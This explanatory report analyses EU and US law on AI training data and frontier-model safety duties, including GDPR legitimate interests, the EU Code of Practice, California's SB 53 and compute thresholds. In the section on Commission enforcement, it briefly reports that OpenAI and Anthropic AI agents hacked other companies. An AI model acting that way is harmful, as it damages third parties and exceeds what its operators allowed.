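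The Cologne ruling depends partly on the objection form. When a company relies on legitimate interests to use personal data, the GDPR lets people object for reasons related to their "particular situation", and Meta's 2024 form asked them to explain how the training affected them. According to the Irish regulator, Meta made the form easier to use and gave longer notice for 2025. But someone without an account may appear in a friend's posts and never receive the notice, so they may not know they can object. An objection that arrives after training also does not remove the data from the model.

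In November 2025, the Commission proposed writing this use of legitimate interests into law through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital rules. The package would have let companies rely on legitimate interests to train and run AI systems, and would have narrowed the definition of personal data. Coded data would not be personal under that definition for a company unable to re-identify anyone, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

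Governments in the Council of the EU disagreed about the AI article and then changed course. They opposed it in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but the position they agreed on 21 October includes a version of it as Article 88bis (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They also kept the existing definition of personal data, a decision that White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* links to regulators' warnings about narrowing it. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

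It is unclear how much Article 88bis would change. Many AI developers already rely on legitimate interests, and the article would settle that disputed practice, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). In *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, the law firm Noerr argued for an explicit rule because it would reduce legal uncertainty and the dependence on consent, which barely works in practice.

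Max Schrems of noyb calls the change "digital expropriation" in noyb's *AI*. According to noyb, the law would assume that an AI company's interest outweighs everyone else's, and the safeguards the Council mentions already apply to any use of data. Rudl reports that the legal ground would remain Article 6, with its right to object, which suggests that the three tests would still apply. But if noyb is right, the company would no longer have to show on the facts that it passes the balancing test, and its file would lack that analysis, the most important part.

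None of this is law yet, though the part of the package that amends the AI Act took effect in July 2026. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and its committees' draft largely preserves people's existing rights over their data, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals surveyed in Irish finance opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent.

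### What researchers measured on consent banners

The best measurements of how companies apply the law to themselves come from consent banners, because anyone can inspect them, whereas companies keep their balancing tests in private files. Websites need consent that meets the GDPR's standard for tracking cookies that their service doesn't require.

In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues examined the banners of 680 popular British websites that used one of five leading consent tools. Only 11.8% of the sites met three minimum conditions: consent had to be an explicit act, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no box could be ticked in advance. In an experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, but the effect helps explain why a site might hide the button.

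*Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2020) checked whether the consent that websites recorded matched what visitors chose. It found 1,426 European sites whose banners used the advertising industry's shared format, and 141 of these registered consent before the visitor had chosen anything. Of 560 sites tested more fully, 54% showed at least one suspected violation, and 27 recorded consent after the visitor had explicitly refused. Both studies covered particular consent tools in the first years of the GDPR, so they don't measure how banners behave today.

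Bouhoula and colleagues (2024) later removed some of that selection by examining 97,000 websites popular in the EU in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*. Of the sites that let visitors refuse cookies, 65.4% probably collected data after a refusal. The software classifies cookies automatically, so some of these cases will be misclassified, but hardly enough to change the overall result.

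On many banners, a visitor who refused consent could still find advertisers on a later screen claiming legitimate interests for similar purposes, each with its own switch. *Investigating Deceptive Design in GDPR's Legitimate Interest* (Kyi et al., 2023) documented misleading designs of this kind. The Belgian regulator had ruled in 2022 that advertisers using the industry's shared template could not rely on legitimate interests for personalised advertising. In 2023 the industry body removed that option from the template for personalised advertising and content. This change closed the exception for hundreds of advertisers at once, which a regulator could hardly have done by reading their files one at a time.

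### An exception that almost nobody can use

Lawmakers can also draft an exception too tightly. The GDPR makes organisations keep records of what they do with personal data, and Article 30(5) exempts those with fewer than 250 employees. Any one of three conditions removes the exemption: the data use is likely to create a risk to people, it is more than occasional, or it involves specially protected data or criminal records. In a 2018 position paper, regulators gave the example of a small organisation that regularly processes data about its own employees. Because this processing is not occasional, the organisation must keep a record of it.

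Nearly every employer runs a payroll, so the exception gives small firms very little relief, although they need records only for the activities that fail the conditions. In May 2025 the Commission proposed raising the limit to 750 employees and withholding the exception only where a high risk is likely. More firms would then qualify, but each would have to judge for itself whether its risk was high, as firms already do when deciding whether they need an impact assessment. The Digital Omnibus, a separate proposal, would make that judgement easier to check by replacing the national lists of projects that do or don't need an assessment with common EU ones.

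### Sound claims and slow checks

Many claims of legitimate interests are valid. Banks that look for stolen cards and companies that defend their networks can't ask thieves or attackers for consent. The EDPB says the ground may apply to fraud prevention and network security, and warns against treating it as a "last resort". The Court of Justice has confirmed that a purely commercial interest can qualify (Privacy Laws & Business, *New EDPB guidelines on legitimate interest open for comment*, 2024). The industry-funded Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2024) stresses that the ground ranks equally with consent. Even the digital rights network EDRi (2026), which opposes the AI article, accepts the ground where a company applies the three tests correctly.

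Nobody knows what share of companies' claims to legitimate interest is sound. *Legitimate interest in practice* (McIntyre, 2026) describes a survey of all 62 public decisions on this ground in which regulators from several countries cooperated, plus five binding EDPB decisions, from December 2018 to June 2025. PPC Land's *EDPB's damning digest* emphasises how often companies misapplied the ground. But regulators mostly examine cases that someone has complained about, so these 67 decisions are weak evidence about the millions of companies that nobody has challenged. McIntyre also found that legitimate interest can mean different things in different countries, so an honest company may get a different answer depending on where it operates.

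Slow enforcement makes weak claims to an exception profitable. Suppose a practice earns a company €100 million a year, a complaint takes five years to resolve, and the company expects a 50% chance of a €200 million fine. It earns €500 million over the five years, and its expected fine is €100 million. A competitor that asked for consent from the start earns less throughout and receives no compensation when the regulator finally rules that consent was required.

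The delay is worse in AI training because the company may finish using the data before anyone examines its reason. Regulators can order a developer to delete a dataset or even a model, according to the EDPB's 2024 opinion. Under the same opinion, the GDPR does not apply to the later operation of an unlawfully trained model if the developer has made it truly anonymous. This is logical, since no personal data remain, but it lets a company keep most of what it gained from the unlawful training.

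Checks before launch can work. In June 2023 Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's Data Protection Commission said it had not seen an impact assessment. Google launched Bard there a month later, with changes. The Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes its dealings with AI companies from 2021 to 2025. From April 2027, a new EU regulation will give authorities 15 months to investigate most cross-border complaints, with up to 12 more for complex ones. That schedule would have been fast for the Meta case, but a frontier AI company can train and release several models in 15 months.

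## Which safety duties may a frontier AI developer skip under current law?

A frontier developer covered by EU or American state law can skip few safety duties outright, but it often decides how much it must do to meet them. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer can release a new model without independent testing if it shows that the model is about as safe as an earlier one. California's SB 53 has fewer such exceptions, because the developer writes most of the detailed rules itself.

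### The "similarly safe or safer" route

A company that signs the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) must assess every covered model for four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation. It can't declare any of the four irrelevant. It must also send the European AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable.

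Several duties become lighter if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company makes this comparison separately for each risk. It starts by choosing a reference model that meets three conditions:

- The model was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it completed a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable and the AI Office has its Model Report.
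- The company knows enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models.
- There is no other reasonable ground to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The company then has to show three things about the new model:

- It does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, state-of-the-art, lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk.
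- It knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater.

The company must leave a safety margin for uncertainty and justify its claim in the Model Report. It does not need the AI Office's approval before release. If the claim holds, these duties fall away:

- Independent evaluators need not test the model for that risk before release.
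- The company need not give independent evaluators free access to the model after release, including to its least restricted version.
- The company need not update its Model Report every six months, provided the model is similarly safe on every identified risk.
- The company need not publish a summary of the Model Report. If all its models qualify, it need not publish a summary of its safety framework either.

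The company still has to identify the risks, run its own evaluations and keep the risks acceptable. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or complete the steps it skipped.

The route makes most sense for a family of models. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, called the clause "pretty broad ranging" and gave the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's large, medium and small models) together. If outside specialists have tested the large model thoroughly, repeating all their work on a weaker one with similar safeguards would add little.

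### A successor that claims the route

Similarity is harder to judge for a successor model than for a smaller version of the same model. Suppose Northgate, the invented AI company, released a model called Heron in March, after outside specialists tested it for biological and hacking risks. In October it wants to release Heron 2, which is better at programming. Heron scored 71% on a biology benchmark and 38% on a hacking benchmark, and Heron 2 scores 72% and 52%. Northgate can't claim the models are similar on hacking, so it needs outside evaluators for that risk, but it can call the one-point difference on biology negligible and skip outside evaluation there.

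But Heron 2 can search scientific databases and use laboratory planning software, which Heron could not. The biology benchmark tests the model without these tools, so Northgate has to consider separately whether they could materially increase the biological risk. Its product team might argue that the tools only find published papers, while a biologist might reply that a beginner's main difficulty is finding the right papers and turning them into a plan. The Code has no numerical test to settle this, and Northgate makes the first decision.

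The choice of benchmark matters too. If both models score 97% on an easy test, the test can't show which has more knowledge of biology. The Code's requirement for state-of-the-art benchmarks should rule that test out, but Northgate again chooses the benchmark. It is also unclear whether Heron 2 could serve as the reference model for Heron 3 after skipping outside testing. If it could, a series of negligible increases might add up to a large one that no outside evaluator examined.

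The exception from six-monthly updates requires similarity on every identified risk, but the exception from publishing a summary omits those words. Northgate could also argue, then, that similarity on biology alone lets it publish nothing about hacking. The AI Office would have a good answer, since signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and reducing these risks.

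Even the AI Office may see the justification late. If it believes a company is acting in good faith, it may accept a short interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. The interim report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, but the detailed case for similarity can come later, in the full report. Heron 2 could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees that case.

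Without the summary, the public may have no way to learn that a company used the route. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* called the summaries a significant improvement on existing practice, in which some companies had published no framework and many model cards omitted safety evaluations. SB 53 partly fills the gap by requiring a large developer to publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing each new frontier model, whatever it has told the AI Office.

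### Going without independent evaluators

A company that can't claim similarity may still release a model without using independent evaluators if it fails to find qualified ones. It must start looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience testing models, good information security and, if it will see confidential information, an agreement to protect it. If the company finds no qualified evaluators, it must explain this in its Model Report and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

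The Code's first draft was stricter than the final text, calling for sufficient independent expert testing before deployment, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The think tank interface then recommended requiring outside assessment by default and exempting developers only if they had searched for an evaluator for four weeks without finding one. Interface argued that there were still few evaluators and that a firm requirement would encourage more to enter the market. The final text includes a search of about the same length, but it also allows exemptions through the similarity route, which interface had not proposed.

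The search exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a company could misuse it. Northgate could offer confidentiality terms so restrictive that every good laboratory declines, then report that it looked and found nobody. Northgate also decides how much weight to give the resulting uncertainty. However, the AI Office can compare companies. If four of Northgate's competitors found biology evaluators in the same month, Northgate would need to explain why it found none.

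### Security exceptions

The Code also exempts a model from all its security duties if the model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model. This exemption is looser than the similarity route because it names no benchmarks and is not on the list of justifications for the Model Report. A model could be worse than a downloadable one at most things and still be better at hacking.

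For other models, the Code lists specific security measures, such as encryption and staff background checks. A company may depart from one if it adopts another that achieves the same objective, and it must explain how in the Model Report. This is a form of comply or explain in which an explanation alone is not enough.

### Refusing to sign

A company can avoid the Code by not signing it, but it must then show the Commission that it complies with the AI Act by other means. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. It does not require the Code's 20-day search for evaluators or its six-monthly reports, so a company that has not signed can skip these if its own methods work equally well.

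A developer may therefore legally refuse to sign the Code, but refusing could be inconvenient. The AI Office's extra requests for information can cover changes to a model throughout its life, according to the Commission guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote. Signing the Code and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the Code in 2025, though Google warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation,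 and that the copyright provisions went too far.

Meta and xAI objected to the rules themselves, as some British and German companies did under their governance codes. These objections have no legal effect, because a company needs no reason to refuse to sign the Code. Only its explanation of how it complies with the law matters. The company gives that explanation to the Commission, so the public can't compare it with the Code as shareholders can compare a board's explanation with the governance code.

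### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before that date (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

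The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, notes that they were more complex than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on what became the first real test of the new powers. The AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other companies, though lawyers disputed whether the Act covered these incidents, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

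Because these inquiries are about incidents, they may show how the AI Office uses its powers, but probably not how strictly it judges a claim that a new model is similarly safe. With so few staff, the office will have to choose which of those claims to examine closely.

### California: the company writes the rule

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten matters. The law itself sets no danger threshold and doesn't require any particular test. For example, a framework must cover the use of outside evaluators, but the law sets no minimum number and doesn't clearly require a company to use any.

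Suppose Northgate promises an outside laboratory trial for every new model, and a competitor promises only to "consider appropriate testing". If neither runs a trial, Northgate has broken its framework and can face a penalty, while the competitor may have complied with its own. The Attorney General could argue that the competitor's framework is too vague to meet the law's requirements, but that is harder to prove than a missed trial, so a cautious lawyer would advise Northgate to promise less.

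Northgate can also change its promise. It doesn't need anyone's approval, but it must publish a justification within 30 days of any "material modification", a term the law doesn't define (DLA Piper, 2025). Northgate could drop the trial on 1 March, release a model on 5 March, and publish the new framework with its reasons on 31 March. The law's text leaves unclear whether the old framework still binds Northgate until then. Under the EU Code, by contrast, Northgate would have to give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it, along with a log of how and why it had changed.

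Northgate's framework must also describe how the company decides when a modified model needs a new public report. If Northgate sets that standard high, it can treat a much stronger Heron 2 as an update and publish no new report.

Unlike the EU Code, the law does not count harmful manipulation as a catastrophic risk, according to METR's July 2026 comparison of the laws. It also excludes the risk from information that is already public in "substantially similar form". That exclusion is sensible for a model that repeats a textbook, but less so for one that gathers scattered facts into a usable plan. The company will usually be the first to decide which its model does. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

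### Good faith and the size of the penalty

SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and for large developers the ban also covers statements about how they follow their frameworks. A company has a defence if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The defence should protect Northgate if its honest trial finds no added danger and a better trial later finds some. But Northgate would struggle to show good faith if it changed the comparison after seeing bad results.

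The defence covers only statements. If Northgate promised a trial and didn't run one, its sincere belief that the model was safe would not excuse the failure. Protecting honest statements is reasonable, because a company that risked a penalty for every mistaken estimate would publish as few estimates as it could. But the Attorney General may then need internal emails or a whistleblower to show what the company believed.

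Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation and added the good-faith defence, according to the analysis for the California State Assembly. They also removed companies' assessments of risk from internal use from public view. The smallest companies that count as large developers have annual revenue of about $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of their revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the EU maximum would be $600 million. A California case could involve several violations, but the law doesn't explain how to count them.

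Smaller frontier developers, like larger ones, must report on new models and critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about risk. However, the penalty clause in AGORA's copy of the text does not mention them.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 largely follow California's law. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought the act closer to California's law and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois followed in July. The table draws mainly on METR's comparison.

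| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Framework | Company writes it | Company writes it, in more detail | Company writes it |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
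| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Similar | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require an independent audit of frontier developers. California and New York have no equivalent, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* also notes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the text passed by the state senate, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from tying the auditor's fee to the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. Its report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements and the reason for it, and assess the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days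 to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

This would make it much harder for Northgate to quietly skip a promised trial. But METR points out that the audit checks whether a company followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. If Northgate's framework requires a filter only for models that give "substantial help", the auditor can check that somebody applied this test but need not object that it is too weak. Illinois also has the same 30-day rule for changes and good-faith defence as California, so Northgate could weaken the test before the audit and pass.

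### Evidence or thin promises

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues defend this latitude as a response to the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and acting too late. They argue that if companies try different methods and disclose the results, legislators can write better rules later. But Ziosi and colleagues do not consider SB 53 sufficient. They want California to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure the government hears enough about serious incidents. Some contributors have since taken jobs close to the subject, which is relevant but doesn't make the argument wrong. One writer is now at Anthropic, another is at the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser is at OpenAI.

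The objection is that a company that writes its own rule has a reason to write a weak one. Most companies' frameworks already scored poorly before SB 53 took effect, with a median of 18% in the 2025 evaluation. The law now penalises companies for breaking specific promises but does much less about vague ones. A company might still promise more to reassure customers or to satisfy the EU, where its framework must be "state-of-the-art".

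A weak framework also weakens the evidence a developer must publish. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the risk assessments conducted under its own framework. METR reads this as requiring the developer to carry out such assessments, which seems right, but the framework still determines how demanding they are. If Northgate's framework calls for a short quiz instead of a laboratory trial, Northgate can comply with the law by publishing the quiz results, which would give legislators very little information about whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

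## Which companies and models fall outside the legal thresholds?

California, New York, Illinois and the EU use training compute to decide which AI models count as the most capable, and California also considers the developer's revenue. A model trained with less compute than the legal threshold can avoid most of the duties that apply to the most capable models, however capable it is. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year were below California's compute threshold.

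### Which duties follow the company and which follow the model

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company is covered as soon as it starts training a model that size. The revenue figure is for the previous calendar year and includes the company's affiliates, which stops Northgate from avoiding the heavier duties by training its models through a small subsidiary, but not from using a genuinely independent partner. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing yet also falls below the revenue threshold.

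The EU presumes that a model above 10^25 operations belongs in the most capable group, but its developer can argue otherwise. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold based on its capabilities. California has no equivalent power, so a model at 9×10^25 operations is outside SB 53 even if it is the best in the world.

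Suppose Northgate trains one model with 2×10^26 operations, then uses a better method to train a stronger one with only 6×10^25. The first model makes Northgate a large frontier developer, so it must publish a safety framework and give staff a channel for anonymous warnings. But the framework has to cover only its frontier models, and Northgate has to publish a report only when it releases one of those. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the law encourages but does not require developers to report critical incidents involving their other models. Northgate would therefore have fewer duties for its stronger model than for its weaker one.

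### Estimating a model's compute

A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 operations per parameter per token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the estimate counts only these active ones.

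Take a model with 2×10^11 active parameters trained on 4×10^13 tokens:

6 × (2×10^11) × (4×10^13) = 4.8×10^25 operations

That is almost five times the EU's line and a little under half of California's.

Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the successful ones. SB 53 also counts the compute used for this, for fine-tuning and for other material modifications, according to the California Department of Technology's copy of the statute. The example model is 5.2×10^25 operations below the threshold, so its reinforcement learning would have to use slightly more compute than its original training for the model to exceed it.

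Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and learning from it takes 6. If the model learns once from everything it writes, each token takes 8 × (2×10^11), or 1.6×10^12 operations, and the model reaches the threshold after about 33 trillion tokens. If Northgate counted only the learning, the model would reach it after 43 trillion. The statute's phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes both, but the statute gives no formula. With 38 trillion tokens, the model would be a frontier model only if the writing counts too.

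### What Anthropic disclosed

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives data on how the company's models have improved since 2023. Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote that these included models that had advanced the frontier and that many had used far fewer operations, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites McCandlish.

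So SB 53 required no release or incident reports for most of the year's Claude models. Anthropic publishes system cards for its major models anyway, but it could stop doing so for those below California's threshold without breaking this part of the state's law. It would still have EU duties for any Claude model above 10^25 operations.

The main unknown is whether Anthropic's largest models exceed the threshold. The statement covers only "most" released models, so some may be above it, and it does not cover the three unreleased models on Kaplan's chart. A commenter under backslashN's post pointed out that the wording is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. If any Anthropic model did, the company is a large frontier developer and its framework is legally binding for that model. If none did, and Anthropic has not started training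 one that will, SB 53's duties for frontier developers would not apply to it. That seems less likely, but Anthropic has not published the figures that would rule it out.

None of this suggests that Anthropic was avoiding the law. It supported SB 53 in the legislature, and it disclosed the awkward fact itself. Compute is also expensive, so a company has an obvious reason to train a model with less of it. Even before SB 53 passed, Anthropic had said that its Sonnet 3.7 model was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note quoted by Willison (2025). The problem is where the law sets the threshold. Maldonado writes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had reached 10^26 when President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced it. California adopted the same number two years later.

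### How ability outruns the count

The most important reason is better training methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on a common scale and estimates that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same ability. At that pace, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.7×10^25 in a year and drop below the EU's threshold about three months later. The estimate is for general ability, and dangerous skills may not follow it closely. But even a much slower rate would make a fixed threshold obsolete within a few years.

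Developers can also stay below the thresholds through distillation, in which a small "student" model is trained on text written by a large "teacher" model and picks up much of its ability. Training a student with 3×10^10 active parameters on 10^13 tokens takes only 1.8×10^24 operations, far below both thresholds. But if the teacher has 5×10^11 active parameters, generating those tokens takes another 10^25. Under the EU AI Act's recitals, training compute includes the generation of synthetic data, so the total would put this student just over the EU threshold. SB 53's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, and even if a court counted it, the total would be far below that law's threshold of 10^26.

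A developer can also leave the model unchanged and let it work longer on each task, which uses more compute. According to *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute's March 2026 results suggested that tests with modest limits on this compute understate what models can do on hacking tasks. Neither California nor the EU counts this compute towards its threshold, because it is used after training. A customer with a large budget may therefore get abilities from a model that the model's training compute would not predict.

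Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, which is 1.6×10^25 operations for the 4.8×10^25 model above. The rule exempts thousands of businesses that make small adjustments to a model for their own use. But stripping the safeguards from a downloadable model can take a tiny fraction of that compute, so the compute threshold is a poor measure of how much more dangerous the model has become.

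California's rule for companies that modify existing models is looser. The original training counts towards the modified model's total, but a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used or intends to use more than 10^26 operations on the model. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered anyone who used at least 3×10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model.

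### Too many models as well as too few

Most forecasters have worried that the thresholds will cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with many models or keep raising the threshold.

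Raising the threshold to 10^27 operations would make California's gap worse. If a leading company can advance the frontier with fewer than 10^26, the higher threshold would spare mediocre models but also exempt more of the best ones. The forecasts may also be too high, because they rest partly on outside estimates of compute, and McCandlish says people tend to overestimate how much Anthropic uses. The commenter under backslashN's post had guessed about 3×10^26 operations for one generation of Claude Opus, and now thinks several Opus models used less than 10^26.

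### Do companies stop just short of a threshold?

In other fields, companies do stay below legal thresholds to avoid extra duties. French companies take on more duties at 50 employees, including profit-sharing and a works council with wider powers. *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported in 2012 that France had 2.4 times as many companies with 49 employees as with 50. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen estimated in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) that the duties cost companies as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would.

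Some of those companies may have adjusted the headcount they reported rather than their hiring. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010), at the French statistics office, found a much weaker drop at 50 employees in payroll records than in the headcounts companies reported on their tax returns. This matters for AI because companies also calculate their own training compute.

American securities law ties several duties to a company's public float, the value of the shares that outsiders hold. For example, many companies have long needed an auditor to vouch for their internal financial controls once their float reaches $75 million. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found that companies cluster below several such thresholds. They estimated, from how far companies would go to stay under them, that disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company 4.1% of its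 market value. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found that companies with a reason to stay under the $75 million threshold invested less and paid out more cash to shareholders.

Nobody has shown that AI developers do the same. Researchers found the French pattern by counting thousands of companies, but only a dozen or so AI companies train models near these thresholds, and few publish their compute. The incentive to stay below the threshold is probably weak in California, where a framework and some reports cost little compared with a training run of that size. It is stronger in the EU, where the threshold is lower and the duties are heavier. A developer planning a run of 1.1×10^25 operations could avoid much of this work by stopping at 9.9×10^24.

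### How the lines moved in drafting

Legislators also changed these thresholds while drafting the laws. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 would have dealt with much of the present problem, because it covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, regardless of its own training compute. After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, the drafters replaced this clause with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that the original clause guarded against missing capable models, while the cost requirement guarded against including models that were cheap to train.

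SB 53 narrowed in a similar way. An earlier California State Assembly analysis records that a committee added a revenue line of $100 million to avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups. By September 2025 the line was $500 million. The committee's later analysis says that the bill's authors made this and other changes "to address opposition concerns". They also:

- excluded foundation models below the compute threshold;
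- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- took away the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

The amendments replaced that last power with a process in which the Department of Technology recommends changes to the legislature every year. This may be the most harmful of the amendments, because a regulator could have responded to Anthropic's disclosure within months, whereas now the legislature has to pass another law.

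New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models and applied only where the compute had cost at least $100 million. According to Maldonado, the March 2026 amendments removed both provisions in favour of California's wording. Removing the cost minimum widened the law slightly, since compute is getting cheaper and a model trained with 10^26 operations may one day cost less than $100 million. The amendments also narrowed the law by excluding distilled models, although distillation is how developers are most likely to produce capable models cheaply. Illinois and a draft federal bill in the House use the same 10^26 threshold.

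Although legislators who narrow a bill in public are not abusing an exception, a company outside the final definition never has to justify leaving anything out, so a regulator has no explanation to question.

### Open-weight developers

SB 53 has no exemption for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. The EU AI Act excuses developers of open-source models from some paperwork, unless the model is in the Act's most capable class.

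The compute thresholds exclude some strong models. V3, released in December 2024 by the Chinese company DeepSeek, was among the strongest open-weight models of its time. DeepSeek reported that it had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, its main training run took about 3.3×10^24 operations, roughly a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

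It's unclear whether the federal government's testing arrangements fill this gap. The White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models in the summer of 2026 but decided not to release it publicly, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #79*, so the public can't check whether it covers open-weight developers. Government testers can download an open-weight model without permission, but only once everyone else can too, and nobody can recall the copies.

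### The case for a simple number

With a compute threshold, a developer can estimate before training starts whether the law will apply. A regulator with access to the company's records can check the compute figure, which is much easier than deciding whether a model gives "substantial help" with a weapon. A university or small business that trains modest models can see immediately that it has no obligations. A threshold based on a model's abilities would track the danger more closely, but every developer would have to test its models to find out whether it was covered, and would have some control over the results.

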